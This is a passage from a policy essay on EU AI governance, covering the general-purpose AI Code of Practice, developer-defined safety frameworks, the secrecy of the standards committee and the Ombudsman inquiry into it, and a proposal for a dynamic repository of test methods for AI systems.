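The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Developers of these models have a code of practice instead, which took much less time to write. In September 2024 the AI Office brought together nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and published three drafts for comment. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, less than ten months after work began and about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

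The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It allows for changing technology by making each developer responsible for its own tests. The developer writes a Safety and Security Framework that defines measurable levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and explains which safeguards the developer will use at each level. The developer must then evaluate its models with state-of-the-art methods.

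Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete half of a set of simulated attacks on company networks. A year later, its new models complete nearly all of them. The test still shows that the safeguards are necessary, but not whether the newest model is much more dangerous than the one before it. The developer should then add harder simulations and perhaps define a higher risk level. Under the code, it has to assess its framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. It also has to update its report to the AI Office on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

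Letting developers set their own tests and danger levels is much faster than revising a European standard, but they can choose tests that suit them. Two companies may also set different levels for the same danger, which makes their results hard to compare. The AI Office can challenge a weak framework, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

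Parts of the code will need interpretation whichever tests developers use. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The code requires developers to allocate four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee the risk, while the manager in charge of a model owns it and internal auditors provide assurance. The report interprets the commitment with the methods lawyers use for legislation, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a checklist. It appeared more than fifteen months after the code, so drafting the code faster had postponed some of the work of making it precise.

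About 25 companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. As with the code on marking, companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

Developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but under the Act only harmonised standards and common specifications give a presumption of conformity. If the Commission decides that a signatory's tests are too weak, the company can't answer that the law presumes them sufficient. Signing still helps, because the Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it can consider their commitments when it sets a fine.

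Withholding the presumption of compliance makes sense for a code of this kind, because a company could otherwise design its own test, pass it and be presumed to have complied with the law.

The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. Under Article 56, it should also encourage changes in light of new standards. Until the code is changed, developers can change their own tests, but the general rules for choosing tests stay as the experts wrote them in 2025.

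### Who can watch a standard being written

The drafts of the code were public, but JTC 21 works largely in private. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, complained to the Commission that the committee published neither minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standard-setting. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union bulletin on the committee's work, carries a notice that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

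The group took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. She asked the Commission how it would review the standards, what it would do about deficient ones, and who takes part in writing them. The Commission replied that it had no official figures on participants' interests. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs them.

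According to the Commission, a March 2025 questionnaire showed that more than half of the committee's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. This suggests a better balance than the critics fear, but the number of experts is a poor measure of their influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, whereas ETUC gets an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on standards in every field. Outsiders also can't tell whose proposals ended up in the text without knowing who employs each expert.

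In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about building materials in Ireland, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development closely. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), the Commission had refused, on copyright grounds, to give two organisations free access to four standards, mostly on toys. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the law that applies to them.

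The Commission reads the 2024 ruling as applying only after it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. It argues that a draft has no legal effect before then, and that releasing it would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. This is a reasonable reading of a judgment about finished standards, but it means that people have no right to see EN 18286 until October 2026, after the last opportunity to influence it has passed. The public enquiry only partly makes up for this, because it shows a nearly finished text and not the choices behind it. DIN also listed the draft of EN 18286 at prices from €149.80.

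In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), decided that her staff needed to meet the Commission to find out whether it could legally require more transparency from the standards bodies. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that in her decision of 25 November she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to push for more openness and made several suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public.

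The committee missed both deadlines even under the confidential procedure. CEN and CENELEC could still argue that more openness would slow them down, because experts might speak less frankly if their names appeared beside every proposal, and companies might send fewer experts. Publishing each expert's employer would take little time, but publishing every working draft would take longer because somebody would have to deal with the comments.

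The conflict between speed and legitimacy is more serious in the emergency measures of October 2025. A small drafting group can settle a text sooner than a full committee, and skipping the formal vote saves months, but fewer people examine decisions such as how to count errors in a text about a job applicant. If the standards bodies use these shortcuts, they have more reason to publish who is in the group and why it chose one method over another.

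### A repository of test methods

Tamponi and colleagues propose a way to keep methods current without rewriting whole standards. Horizontal standards would define common principles and terms, while sector standards would identify the risks in each field and where they arise in a product's life. A "dynamic repository" would collect best practices, benchmarks and experience from regulatory sandboxes, and providers could use it to propose new methods and share what they had learned.

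The standard for recruitment might require providers to test for photographed CVs, career breaks and hidden instructions. The repository would hold the actual tests. If researchers found a new way to hide instructions in a PDF, the people running the repository could add a test within weeks without changing the standard.

The difficulty is the legal status of the new test. Tamponi and colleagues want providers to contribute "informative" methods, which in standards means guidance rather than requirements. Guidance can change quickly because nobody's compliance formally depends on it. If a cited standard granted the presumption of conformity to every provider that used a test from the repository, each new entry would have legal consequences without the assessment the Commission has to make. The Commission could solve this by assessing and citing a dated collection of tests once a year, while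 newer entries remained guidance.

The repository would also need an editor with the authority to reject and remove methods. Providers know their products best, but they benefit from tests that make those products look good, and few will voluntarily report their own failures. A long list of approved tests would also make it easy for them to pick the most flattering one. The standard for each field could limit this by making some tests compulsory and requiring providers to explain why they left out others.

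Tests in an open repository would go out of date like any other public benchmark. To slow this down, the repository could publish the method and sample questions while an independent laboratory kept the remaining questions private. Each entry could also have a date for its next review.

Even as guidance, a well-run repository could help a small screening firm tell when a method has become part of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". An entry that independent experts had reviewed and several providers had used would be good evidence that it had. An authority could then ask the firm why it hadn't used the method, and the firm would have known that it might be asked.
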